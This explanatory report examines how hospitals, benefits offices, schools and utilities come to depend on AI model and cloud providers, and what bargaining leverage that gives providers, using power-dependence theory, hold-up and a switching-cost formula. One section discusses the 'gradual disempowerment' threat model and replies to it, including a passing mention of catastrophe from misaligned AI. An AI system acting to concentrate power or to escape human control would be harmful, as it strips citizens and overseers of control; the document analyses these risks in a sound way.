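# Dependence on AI Providers for Essential Services and the Leverage It Creates

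## How essential services come to rest on AI providers

Hospitals, benefits offices, schools and power companies have bought software and computing from private suppliers for decades. Since about 2023, more and more of what they buy has included a large language model, which is a program trained on enormous amounts of text to do tasks such as reading a letter, summarising a case file or drafting a reply. Few organisations can afford to build a leading model, so most public bodies rent access to one that runs on machines owned by the supplier or by a cloud company, which rents out computing from its data centres. If a benefits office cannot do its work without a supplier, the supplier (or the government with authority over the supplier) may be able to make the office accept terms it would otherwise refuse.

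An essential service, such as hospital care, benefit payments, schooling, power or water, is one whose loss quickly harms people who have no ready substitute. An AI provider is a company that supplies an AI model, or the cloud it runs on, to other organisations. An integrator builds a provider's model into a system for a particular customer. One company can be both. Microsoft, for example, rents out cloud computing and also sells Copilot, an office assistant that contains other companies' models. A service depends on a supplier if it could not keep its normal standard for long after that supplier stopped. Many services use AI every day without depending on a provider in this sense.

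### One benefits claim, layer by layer

In an invented but ordinary case, someone claims a disability benefit and sends in a form with thirty pages of doctors' letters. The caseworker opens the claim and sees a one-page summary beside the documents. The caseworker's software produced that summary by sending the letters and a written instruction over the internet to an AI model, which returned the text a few seconds later.

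The benefits office has the most control over the application on the caseworker's screen. It can switch the summary off, and the caseworker can ignore the summary and read the letters. But the office may have few firms to choose from. Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues interviewed seventeen people who work on or with AI in the UK public sector for *Fault Lines* (2026). One said that a very small number of specialist firms sell council software, and that they want to add their own AI and charge for it. Another said councils were "at the mercy of vendors" when they asked for changes.

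The integrator writes the instruction, picks the model and decides which documents go to it. If it changes any of these, what the caseworker reads also changes, and the caseworker may not notice. An integrator can also stop the service by ending support. Contract values give a rough idea of how few large integrators there are. Lyu and colleagues put Microsoft's contracts with the UK public sector at over £1 billion since 2018, nearly three times those of Palantir, the US data-analysis company in second place.

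The application then reaches the model through an API (application programming interface), a paid connection that lets one program send requests to another. The model's provider can limit how many requests it accepts, retire a version of the model, suspend an account, or refuse some uses under its terms of use. It can also change the model's behaviour. Singh and Sengupta (2025) point out in *Sovereign AI* that continuous updates can shift a system away from what a government originally approved, so an office that tested a model in March may be running a somewhat different one by September.

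Three companies receive nearly all the spending at this layer. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a yearly report from a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimates that Anthropic had 55% of business spending on model APIs in September 2026, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. The firm surveyed nearly 400 decision-makers at US businesses, according to a Chinese newspaper account by 岳 (2026), *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, so the shares are at best a proxy for what public bodies buy, and a poor one outside the United States. The shares also change quickly, as Anthropic had 40% a year earlier and Google 21%.

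Spending understates the use of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. These models received only 4% of the money but processed 19% of the tokens (the word fragments that models process). The shares differ because open models are cheaper, averaging $0.13 per million tokens against about $0.70 for closed ones, according to 岳. Chinese developers' models received 89% of what US businesses spent on open models.

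AI models run in the cloud, and a cloud company can suspend a customer, ration scarce computing capacity, or break down. Amazon Web Services had 26% of the world cloud market in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to Synergy Research Group figures in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Over the previous year, Google gained three points and Amazon lost three, but the three companies' combined share barely changed, from 62% to 61%.

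Of more than 1,100 central and local public bodies in the UK, 95% spent money on the largest clouds in 2023/24, according to an analysis by Computer Weekly and the data firm Tussell. The share rises to 99% when software that runs on those clouds is included. Stan (2026), in *Britain's US cloud habit is now a billion-pound risk*, reports that £9.9 billion went to the big cloud companies or their resellers, 55% of what the public sector spent with major technology suppliers. The 95% figure counts a body that spends very little the same as one that runs everything in the cloud, so it is a poor measure of how much public bodies depend on the cloud.

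Chips and electricity are at the bottom of the supply chain. US firms design most advanced AI chips, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them, as Singh and Sengupta note. Manufacturing is the most concentrated layer. The Taiwanese company TSMC had a record 72.5% of the world's contract chipmaking in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). These shares cover all contract-made chips, not only those for AI. A local network company, usually with no competitor in its area, delivers electricity to the data centre.

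A high market share at one layer doesn't by itself let a company stop the caseworker's summary. If TSMC closed its factories tomorrow, the chips already in data centres would keep working, and the benefits office would be affected months or years later through higher prices and scarce capacity. The model provider, the cloud company and the electricity network can each cut off the summary within minutes. The integrator falls somewhere in between, depending on whether its software runs on its own servers or the customer's. One company may also operate at several layers, as Google does by selling a model, the cloud service beneath it and access to chips of its own design.

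### The same model under several products

A government that looks only at its list of suppliers can miss much of its dependence on AI providers. *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government 'for the People'?* (Goodwin and Salem, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude runs inside three products that are common across the US federal government: Palantir's platforms, Microsoft's Copilot and Amazon's Bedrock. An agency could buy all three, believe it had spread its risk over three companies, and lose functions in each product if Claude stopped. How much it lost would depend on whether the product could switch to another model. Bedrock offers customers a choice of models, but a customer who has built a tool around one of them still has to make and test the change.

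Goodwin and Salem add that programmers have used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to write software whose origin nobody can identify afterwards. This is a problem for a government that wants to remove every trace of a supplier, but it matters much less for dependence, because finished code keeps running without the tool that wrote it. Losing the tool would slow only repairs and new features.

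Software that a government builds itself can also depend on an outside model. The UK government's Consult, which sorts the public's responses to official consultations, is one of a set of in-house tools called Humphrey. Consult runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm*.

### Four deployments and a one-week test

A service depends on a supplier, rather than merely using it, if it could not keep its normal standard for a week after losing that supplier without warning. A week is long enough to exhaust overtime and goodwill, and too short to buy and install a replacement. The cut-off is a little arbitrary. An intensive-care ward would want to ask about the next ten minutes, and an office that pays benefits monthly might get through a bad week with nobody outside noticing. But answering the question requires looking at what staff would actually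 do, which figures on the number of users do not show.

In health, one of the largest documented deployments is at Kaiser Permanente, a US hospital and insurance group. In August 2024 it announced that it would offer Abridge's AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note, at 40 hospitals and more than 600 medical offices. Doctors in the group's northern California practice reported in the journal NEJM Catalyst in 2025 that about 7,000 physicians had used AI scribes in some 2.5 million visits over 63 weeks, and had saved nearly 16,000 hours of writing, or a little over twenty seconds a visit. Doctors could go back to typing for a week, so on these figures the service passes the test. Heavy users save more than the average, though, and would find that week miserable. The figures also don't show what would happen if clinics filled the saved time with extra appointments,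 in which case losing the scribe would mean overrunning or cancelled visits.

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which administers benefits, gave Microsoft 365 Copilot to about 3,500 of its staff in a trial from October 2024 to March 2025. They used it to search for information, summarise documents and draft emails, and the department's evaluation estimated that it saved each user 19 minutes a day. A department with more than 80,000 staff can do without that for a week. The effect of an outage depends heavily on which supplier fails, however. Losing Copilot would be a nuisance, but losing everything from Microsoft, including the email and documents that Copilot searches, would be more serious. A time-saving study doesn't show whether payments would still go out on time in that case. Finding out would require the results of a drill in which staff worked without those systems, and public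 bodies seldom publish such results.

In education, the example is Estonia's AI Leap, a national programme for upper secondary schools. The Estonian Ministry of Education and Research's *Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative* set out a plan to include 20,000 students and 3,000 teachers in September 2025, and another 38,000 students and 2,000 teachers a year later. Eurydice, the EU's education information network, reported in November 2026 that the programme was expanding across vocational education. Its study app has reached nearly all of the country's 154 upper secondary schools and runs on ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's product for education, according to GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*. The app gives short answers, in Estonian except during language lessons, and Apolitical reports that it can spot warning signs in a chat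 and direct the student to local support services. The ministry looked for a European supplier, and an official told The Innovator's *Focus On AI* that talks with the French company Mistral began but that its product was not ready.

Estonian schools use AI widely, but teaching does not currently depend on OpenAI. *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026), in the Estonian teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht, reports that 95% of the nearly 800 teachers in a spring survey used AI at work, mostly ChatGPT, with a third also using Google's Gemini. *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of OpenAI's own report on its school projects, says that teachers who estimated their time savings put them at only 1.8 hours a week on average, and that 182 respondents rated the study app 3.07 out of 5. If OpenAI vanished for a week, the app would stop, but lessons would continue, and many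 teachers already have a Gemini account.

That could change as schools redesign courses around the app. AI Leap commissioned and summarised a risk assessment by a University of Tartu team. The team's twelve risks include a supplier failure that impedes education, a price rise that strains the state budget, and the possibility that an app under outside control might convey values at odds with Estonia's. The team stresses that these are scenarios to prepare for and may never happen.

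The infrastructure case is Diablo Canyon, a nuclear power station that supplies close to a tenth of California's electricity. Its owner, the utility PG&E, announced in November 2024 that it was installing Neutron Enterprise, a tool from the start-up Atomic Canyon, in a rollout that ran into 2025. Staff use the tool to search and summarise the plant's technical documents, and it has no part in running the reactor. It runs on Nvidia hardware at the plant. Of the four deployments, this one passes most easily, because staff could search the records the old way and the tool could keep running on PG&E's machines if Atomic Canyon stopped operating, provided the licence allows it.

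On the evidence from 2024 to 2026, all four look more like use than dependence, because they mostly help people who still know how to do the work. That condition needs watching. A benefits office that cuts its caseworkers because summaries let fewer people handle more claims will move from use to dependence without signing a new contract. Public services are under pressure to make such cuts. Lyu and colleagues describe them as under severe financial strain, and cite a 2025 survey in which 95% of UK councils were using or exploring generative AI.

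### Who wants what

The parties along this chain want different things. The provider wants revenue and a say over how customers use its model. The integrator wants to keep the customer while paying the provider as little as possible, so it has a reason to switch to a cheaper model if the contract allows. The public body wants to meet its deadlines within its budget. The provider's home government has security and foreign-policy aims that may suit neither the company nor its customers. Goodwin and Salem recount that the US Department of Defense labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk when the company refused to let it use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A foreign hospital that used Claude would have had no say in the dispute.

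The citizen wants a correct decision, an explanation of it, and some privacy, and is the only one of the five with no contract anywhere in the chain. Sometimes the public body has no contract either. Interviewees told Lyu and colleagues that council staff were secretly pasting sensitive case notes into ChatGPT, and one said traffic to it was increasing by well over a thousand users a month. Such a council cannot run the one-week test properly, because it doesn't know everything its staff would lose.

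## The case that dependence gives providers power

A council that doesn't know what it would lose without ChatGPT is badly placed to bargain over it. People who think AI providers have a lot of leverage over public services point to weaknesses like this. Leverage is the ability to get a customer or a state to accept terms, or act in ways, that it would refuse if it could leave easily. The argument doesn't depend on any provider having made a threat, and most of the theory behind it is decades older than the technology.

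### Power as the other side's dependence

The sociologist Richard Emerson (1962) argued in *Power-Dependence Relations* that calling someone powerful means little without saying over whom, so he defined power through dependence. One party depends on another more if it cares more about something the other controls, and less if it can easily get that thing elsewhere. The other party's power equals that dependence, and is measured by how much resistance the other party could overcome. A benefits office has to pay its claimants, so it can't decide to care less about paying them. Its position with an AI provider therefore rests almost entirely on its outside option, which is the best result it can get if their deal ends.

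Emerson treated power as a potential that shows only when the stronger party demands something the weaker party would rather refuse, so a provider that has never made a threat may still be able to make one. A benefits office and its provider depend on each other, because the provider wants the office's money, but the party that depends less has the advantage. If the two parted, a provider with thousands of customers could earn slightly less that quarter, while the office might miss a scheduled round of benefit payments.

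The economist Albert Hirschman had already applied a similar idea to states in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Economists almost completely ignored the book when it came out, according to Barry Eichengreen, who wrote about its revival in 2026. Its central idea, the "influence effect", is that a dominant state can arrange its trade so that an interruption would hurt its partners more than itself. Hirschman's main case was Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe in the 1930s. He argued that generous terms increased German influence, since a partner that gains a lot from trade has a lot to lose if it stops. His theory also explains how someone other than the supplier can gain the leverage. If foreign hospitals depend on a US company, the US government can use their dependence by giving the company orders, even if the company objects.

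Hirschman returned to the problem from the customer's side in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). An unhappy customer can leave, which he called exit, or complain and press for changes, which he called voice. Voice works better when the supplier believes the customer may leave. A benefits office that can't leave its provider has only voice, and so does a claimant who can't go to another benefits office. Hirschman added that a "lazy monopoly" may be glad to see its sharpest critics go. A Washington Monthly essay on his work gives the example of private schools, which draw away the parents who would have fought hardest to improve the public ones. Similarly, if a large ministry with good engineers built its own AI system, the small councils still using the provider could lose the customer most able to win a better contract for everyone.

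### How a competitive purchase turns into hold-up

Competition among companies that sell good models may not protect an office once it has committed to one of them. Economists developed this argument for factories and machines. In the 1970s, Oliver Williamson described how a market with many bidders can shrink to a few once the parties have committed themselves, and how one side may then take advantage. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) works through a numerical example.

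The owner of a printing press installs it for a publisher who agrees to pay $5,500 a day. This just covers the owner's costs, which are $1,500 a day to run the press and $4,000 a day for its purchase price. Once the press is in place, the next-best offer is $3,500 a day, from a second publisher. The first publisher can now claim that it can't afford the agreed price and cut the payment to slightly above $3,500, and the owner does best to accept. The publisher can gain nearly $2,000 a day by waiting until the owner has made the investment. This is hold-up, which means demanding better terms after the other side has made investments that are worth little outside the deal.

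The customer exploits the supplier in that version, but Klein and colleagues thought the reverse might be more realistic. A publisher with no other press quickly available has a lot to lose, so the press owner can demand more money, perhaps by alleging breakdowns or unusually high maintenance costs. Such claims are hard to disprove in court. Even a perfectly enforceable contract leaves the publisher vulnerable, because it can't delay the newspaper until a court rules.

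A provider can gain this power without a monopoly. Klein and colleagues stressed that it can happen even in a market open to competitors, because the buyer becomes dependent after the purchase. Ten AI companies might bid to supply a benefits office's system. Two years later, the office has written its instructions, tests and staff training around the winner's model, and the other nine companies are much less useful to it than when they bid. The office is then locked in, meaning that the cost of switching keeps it with a supplier it would otherwise leave.

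Klein and colleagues also noticed that newspapers usually owned their presses while book publishers usually rented. A newspaper has to be printed on time every day, whereas a book can wait a few weeks and be printed by a press anywhere in the country. Hospitals and benefits offices are much more like newspapers. On this theory, they have an unusually strong reason to own the AI systems they rely on, but most of them rent those systems.

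### What switching costs do to the price

A short formula gives the highest price that a locked-in customer will pay:

W = p + S/T

W is the highest yearly price the customer will pay before leaving, p is the yearly price a rival would charge, S is the switching cost (everything the customer must spend or lose to move), and T is the number of years over which the customer spreads that cost. Over T years, staying at price W costs W × T, while leaving costs p × T + S. The customer is indifferent when the two are equal, and dividing by T gives the formula. It ignores interest and assumes the rival's service is just as good.

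A hypothetical benefits agency could switch to a rival provider that charges $22 million a year. Switching would also cost $90 million once, for rebuilding and retesting software, retraining staff, and temporarily running two systems side by side. The agency plans five years ahead, so the most it would pay its present provider is W = 22 + 90/5 = $40 million a year. That provider spends $12 million a year serving the agency. Any price between $12 million and $40 million leaves both sides better off than if they parted, so they have $28 million a year to bargain over. If they split this equally, the price is $26 million.

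If the agency had kept its instructions and test cases in a form that other models could use, cutting the switching cost to $30 million, W would fall to $28 million and the price under an equal split to $20 million. The agency would save $6 million a year without switching, or $30 million over five years, so that is the most it should have been willing to spend to make switching easier. With no switching cost, the price would be $17 million, so lock-in under the original figures costs the agency $9 million a year.

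The price also depends heavily on the planning horizon. A minister who expects to leave office in two years may count only those two years, in which case W rises to $67 million and the price to $39.5 million. The provider's alternatives matter too. If computing capacity is scarce and the provider could earn a $6 million profit by selling it to someone else, it won't accept less than $18 million, and the equal split rises from $26 million to $29 million. The equal split is only a convenient assumption, and a side that can wait will usually get more than half.

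The agency would accept any deal that was no worse for it than paying $26 million, so the provider could take part of that amount in concessions instead of money. It could charge $17 million, the price without lock-in, and take the other $9 million in concessions such as weaker audit rights, permission to reuse case records, or a promise not to fund an alternative. An auditor who compared prices across suppliers would find nothing wrong.

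This is one reason to be careful with cheap deals. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys for US federal agencies, announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would let agencies use their AI tools for $1 each. Edwards (2025), in *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks To Public Procurement*, argues that the offer will lead agencies to build AI into their work faster and on a larger scale, and so to rely on the two companies. In the formula, a $1 price doesn't change W at first, but every tool an agency builds on the cheap model adds to S. The deals could also be ordinary competition for a large customer, in which case taxpayers got a bargain. The price and terms at renewal would be much better evidence of which explanation is right than the discount is.

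### What a provider could get, and who would bear it

A price increase affects the state first, and citizens later if the agency covers the extra $9 million by closing offices or answering fewer calls.

Terms of use, the provider's rules on what its model may do and for whom, also bind the state directly. In the dispute over Claude and the US Department of Defense, Goodwin and Salem point out that Anthropic's resolve, rather than any law or oversight body, kept the department from using the model in autonomous weapons. Many citizens will be glad of that result, but the company could change its mind, and voters have no say in either decision. The government announced its ban on Anthropic's products as a six-month phase-out and later softened it. Goodwin and Salem take the slow timetable as a sign that the security concern wasn't genuine, but it would also make sense if the government couldn't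 remove the product any sooner. The government had some power too, since it could threaten the company's business with every Pentagon contractor.

If a provider withdrew its service altogether, citizens would suffer first, and more than ministers would. A benefit claimant with no savings might miss a rent payment. That harm makes withdrawal an awkward threat for a company to make, and carrying it out would also lose the company revenue and alarm its other public customers. The threat is more believable when the company's own government could order the withdrawal, or when the company wants to leave that line of business anyway.

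A provider can change a model's behaviour without negotiating with its customers. Suppose an update shortens the summaries in a benefits office, and the model starts to leave out symptoms that come and go. Some claimants would lose money, and neither they nor their caseworkers would know why. It is a stretch to call most such changes leverage, because offices usually welcome updates and the provider probably means no harm. A change becomes leverage when the office notices the problem and objects but has to accept it, though citizens bear nearly all of the damage in either case.

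A provider also learns about the state. Edwards warns that companies could retain or repurpose government data, that a court could subpoena it, and that US freedom of information and privacy laws don't hold private companies to the standards that bind agencies. Those risks fall on the citizens whose records the provider holds. Separately, the provider may understand the state's dependence better than the state does. Contracts often forbid the provider to train on a customer's documents, but it still has to count requests for billing. It can see which offices use the model, at what hours, and how quickly use is growing. An agency that overestimates its switching cost will accept worse terms than it needs to, and the provider is well placed to notice the mistake.

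Political deference is the hardest channel to observe. Charles Lindblom, a political scientist, argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business has a "privileged position" in democracies. Governments can't order companies to invest or hire, and politicians who preside over a slump tend to lose elections. Officials therefore learn to consider what business needs before anyone lobbies them. An AI provider has this advantage and also runs some of the government's own systems, so a regulator considering a large fine may hear from a worried health ministry before hearing from the company.

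Emerson described two ways that weaker parties adapt in this situation. They may change their own values so that the stronger party's demands hurt less, which he called cost reduction, and which leaves the imbalance as it was. An example is an official who comes to believe that audit rights never mattered much. They may also give the stronger party status, in the hope that it will come to value the relationship more. At the G7 summit in France in June 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman held bilateral meetings with heads of government under a protocol normally associated with states, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Power Concentrated In Private Firms Poses Strategic Challenge For Western Governments*. That is weak evidence of deference, since leaders have many reasons to meet the head of a large company. Deference leaves few traces because nobody makes a demand, so the claim that it occurs is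 hard to refute. A good test would be whether regulators treat AI companies that supply the government more gently than similar companies that don't. If they do, citizens are less well protected, including those who never use a public service that runs on AI.

### Losing the means to do without

The agency's alternatives may get worse the longer it uses AI, because people who no longer do a job leave, retire or forget how to do it. Suppose the invented agency could at first go back to caseworkers for a total of $35 million a year. It would never pay a provider more than that, so W is $35 million, and the equal split gives a price of $23.5 million. Some years later, the caseworkers have left, and so have the supervisors who could have trained new ones. W returns to $40 million and the price rises to $26 million, although neither the provider nor its rival has done anything.

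The change is larger than the extra $2.5 million suggests. An agency without caseworkers can still switch AI providers, and competition and open-weight models may make that easier. But it can no longer operate without AI, so it has no alternative if every available model does something it dislikes.

Goodwin and Salem argue that the loss of staff also changes who makes policy. US agencies normally write binding rules through notice-and-comment rulemaking: the agency publishes a draft, the public responds, and career civil servants do most of the work. Once an AI system handles the cases, the policy people experience depends on how the system is configured, which officials largely decide when they buy it. An instruction about how a model should weigh a doctor's letter could matter more to claimants than the published rule on disability. The public has fewer chances to take part in purchasing,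 and political appointees can dominate it more easily. Goodwin and Salem call AI a second wave of outsourcing. The first wave replaced public workers with private ones, and the second replaces both with privately developed systems. Civil servants have also acted as a check on their superiors. A career official's disclosure drew attention to the first Trump administration's attempt to withhold military aid from Ukraine and led to impeachment proceedings.

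The mechanism is plausible, but Goodwin and Salem rely mainly on one defence dispute and don't count how many decisions have moved from rulemaking to purchasing. Their example of a remedy shows that this shift isn't inevitable. Congress restricted purchases from certain Chinese companies in a 2019 defence act, and agencies then wrote the detailed rules in the usual way. A legislature can do the same for AI if it acts while it still has officials who understand the systems.

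*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) takes the long-run argument much further. It observes that states serve their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers, which has given states reasons to provide schools and extend the vote. Police and soldiers can also refuse orders. If AI does more of this work, the state needs its citizens less. Under Emerson's definition, citizens' power over the state equals the state's dependence on them, so their power falls too. Elections could continue, but officials would lose less by ignoring voters. The paper compares this to "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income and tend to answer less to their citizens because they don't have to tax them.

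They also expect that fixing one part of the problem will often make another part worse. If people lose their wages to AI, for example, the state could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. But people would then depend for their income on a state that no longer needed their taxes, and the state would depend on AI companies for revenue as well as services. A country whose AI suppliers book their profits abroad might be even worse off, because it would lose tax revenue from wages without gaining any from AI profits.

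The link between usefulness and political power may be weaker than this argument suggests. States already spend heavily on pensioners and on people too disabled to work, largely because they vote or because other voters think it right. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one afterwards. The process had also hardly begun when Kulveit and colleagues wrote, since by their own figures labour's share of US national income had stayed at around 60% for over a century. The defenders' best answer is that pensioners today live among a majority who work and pay taxes, and nobody has seen a democracy without that majority.

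The most detailed reply, a set of rough notes called *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, focuses on the claim that all humans could lose power. The notes assume that AI systems are aligned, meaning roughly that they do what the people in charge of them want. They argue that when wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems somehow earned money of their own, governments could tax it at more than 50%. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and are few enough to agree on a way to prevent it. By the notes' guess, a world in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. The notes add that a slow process gives people time to respond, and that handing decisions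 to well-aligned AI might be good for everyone, since human officials are often selfish or incompetent.

One of the paper's authors answered a similar objection in a comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. The author argued that even if everyone had a perfectly loyal AI representative, the representatives might fail to solve collective problems such as an arms race, because cleverer negotiators can also make cleverer threats. The author was not certain of this, and thought the main question was whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter.

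Despite that disagreement, both sides largely accept that a state which doesn't need its citizens' labour will have less reason to look after them, and that power may then gather among capital owners, business executives and government officials. The heads of AI companies would be among them. The best reply to gradual disempowerment therefore rejects its most extreme conclusion but makes the case that AI providers gain power a little stronger.

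Jedlička (2026) makes a different objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, and this one does weaken that case. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that speeds the process up but leave out feedback that would slow it down, so in their account society slides towards disaster "without meaningful opposition". People interpret what is happening to them, organise, and fight back: claimants sue, unions strike, and parties campaign against unpopular systems. Kulveit and colleagues did consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but replied that companies would use their growing wealth to influence both politics and culture. That shows resistance could fail, but it doesn't justify leaving resistance out of the forecast. Jedlička also lists lock-in among the forces that shape how societies adopt AI, and for public services, what a backlash can achieve may depend on when it comes.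 If voters turn against an automated benefits system after two years, the government can put the caseworkers back in charge, but after fifteen years it may have to ask the provider to help train them.

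## The case that the leverage is limited

The argument that AI providers have great leverage assumes that a public service has no good alternative to its provider, and that the provider could easily do without that service's business. Sceptics dispute both assumptions. They add that a state can change the law when it dislikes a deal, and that governments have bought weapons, drugs and software from private companies for generations without handing over control.

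### Rival models and falling prices

David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote in November 2025 that the United States had at least five companies making leading models and that "if one fails, others will take its place" (reported in Newsio, 2025).

Customers do seem to notice when a provider falls behind. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter of 2026, down from 144% in the quarter before (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) links the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with OpenAI's in practical use. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old (Azhar, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*), so a provider that stopped improving might soon have little to sell. But many of those customers may have just moved from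 one version of Claude to the next. Menlo Ventures estimates that Google lost more than half its share of business spending in a year. That looks like better evidence of switching, although a company can lose share in such a fast-growing market without losing customers.

Prices for a fixed level of ability have fallen steeply. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that a model matching GPT-3.5 on a standard exam-style test cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024. Customers who always want the newest model save much less. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, or roughly 3% of what it would otherwise have earned. A benefits office that only needs letters summarised can make do with the ability of older models and save more.

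In the formula W = p + S/T, competition lowers p, the price a rival would charge. Suppose the rival's offer to the invented benefits agency halves, from $22 million to $11 million a year, and the present provider's costs also halve, to $6 million. The most the agency would pay then falls from $40 million to $29 million, and an equal split lowers the price from $26 million to $17.5 million. The agency would pay only $8.5 million without switching costs, so lock-in still costs it $9 million a year, the same as before, and makes up about half of the new price.

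### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models limit what any provider can charge, because any competent hosting company can run them. Their lag behind the best closed models depends on the measure. The research group Epoch AI put the average lag at four months in the first part of 2026, on an index that combines many tests. The gap in ability was similar to that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier estimate by the group was three months.

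The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026, and about seven for a visual reasoning test that uses photos of IKEA furniture assembly. The UK government's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months in cyber, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). An analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public, but eight to ten on private ones. A likely reason is that public questions end up in training data, so the private figure is probably the better guide to how a model would handle an office's own documents.

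A short lag can also mean a sizeable gap in ability when the best models are improving quickly. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. That matched a closed model released only 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The nine-point gap may make no difference to a summary of a doctor's letter, but it could matter a lot to a power company defending itself against attackers who use the best model they can get.

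Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that models have become a commodity. The training data are mostly public, so they protect no company from competition. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek matched a leading OpenAI model at a reported training cost of under $6 million. Grogan expects profits to move to companies that build applications on models. A government that has downloaded an open model can keep using it whatever a vendor decides.

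The last point is sound, provided the government also has machines and staff to run the model. The claim that open models have caught up conflicts with every measurement above. Early evidence also goes against Grogan's forecast about profits. Anthropic's revenue rose from under $5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, when the paper appeared, to $17 billion in the third. And if integrators did take over from model companies, a benefits office might end up depending on an integrator instead.

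Rival and open models don't help much if an office can't move its data, instructions and tests to them. The US Department of Defense said in June 2026 that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models in about three months (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*). This supports the view that the leverage is limited, but few public bodies have the Pentagon's money or engineers, and even the Pentagon may have had up to a third of its workflows left to move.

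### How badly a provider needs its customers

AI providers have committed to spending so much that losing customers could endanger them. Anthropic's filings for its planned stock-market listing show $895.4 billion in commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). About $70 billion is due within twelve months, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). That is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate.

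Many of Anthropic's customers pay by usage and have made no commitment beyond the current year, while the company must make minimum payments for computing capacity whether or not it uses it. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that the five largest customers supplied about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If that share held in the third quarter, they paid about $4.2 billion that quarter. Anthropic's operating profit for the quarter, before stock-based pay and some charitable charges, was 15% of revenue, or about $2.5 billion. Losing all five customers would have turned that profit into a loss unless the company cut its costs.

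Losing a customer could have reduced Anthropic's losses, at least for now. Nolan reports that Anthropic blamed its official operating loss of $567 million mainly on computing bought under short-term deals, which costs much more than computing under its long-term contracts. When a customer leaves, a company that is short of capacity can buy less short-term computing or serve someone else. Customers should gain bargaining power as the long-term data centres open, particularly if demand is then weaker than expected.

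Anthropic is also not close to running out of money. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and most of its $23.3 billion net loss was an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares. Mowshowitz calculates that in the first half of the year, the business took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent.

Large customers acting together could hurt a provider like Anthropic, but a single public body usually can't. If Anthropic supplied the invented benefits agency at $26 million a year, the agency would be one of roughly 250 customers paying $10 million or more. If it left, Anthropic would lose an amount it earns in about three and a half hours. The agency might not be bargaining with Anthropic directly, since Fried notes that nearly half of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through marketplaces run by Amazon,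 Google and Microsoft. Those three are also Anthropic's investors, suppliers and competitors, and they have far more power over it than any ministry that buys from it.

Public customers may matter more for a provider's reputation than for its revenue. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors government attitudes could hurt its relations with customers, and adds that companies routinely give such warnings. Providers also worry about losing private customers. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential."

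A provider with large fixed costs has equally strong reasons to keep customers who might leave and to charge more to those who can't. It makes sense for the provider to offer discounts to businesses that are comparing models and recover the money from locked-in public services when their contracts are renewed. Its need for revenue therefore protects a benefits office only if the office can leave.

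### What a state can do to a supplier

A contract dispute between two companies usually ends in a settlement or in court, but a state can also change the law that governs the contract. It can tax a provider, investigate and prosecute it, bar it from public contracts, or refuse planning permission and grid connections for its data centres. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for suppliers of general-purpose models. In an emergency, British ministers can make regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 to requisition property, although these last at most 30 days before new ones are needed.

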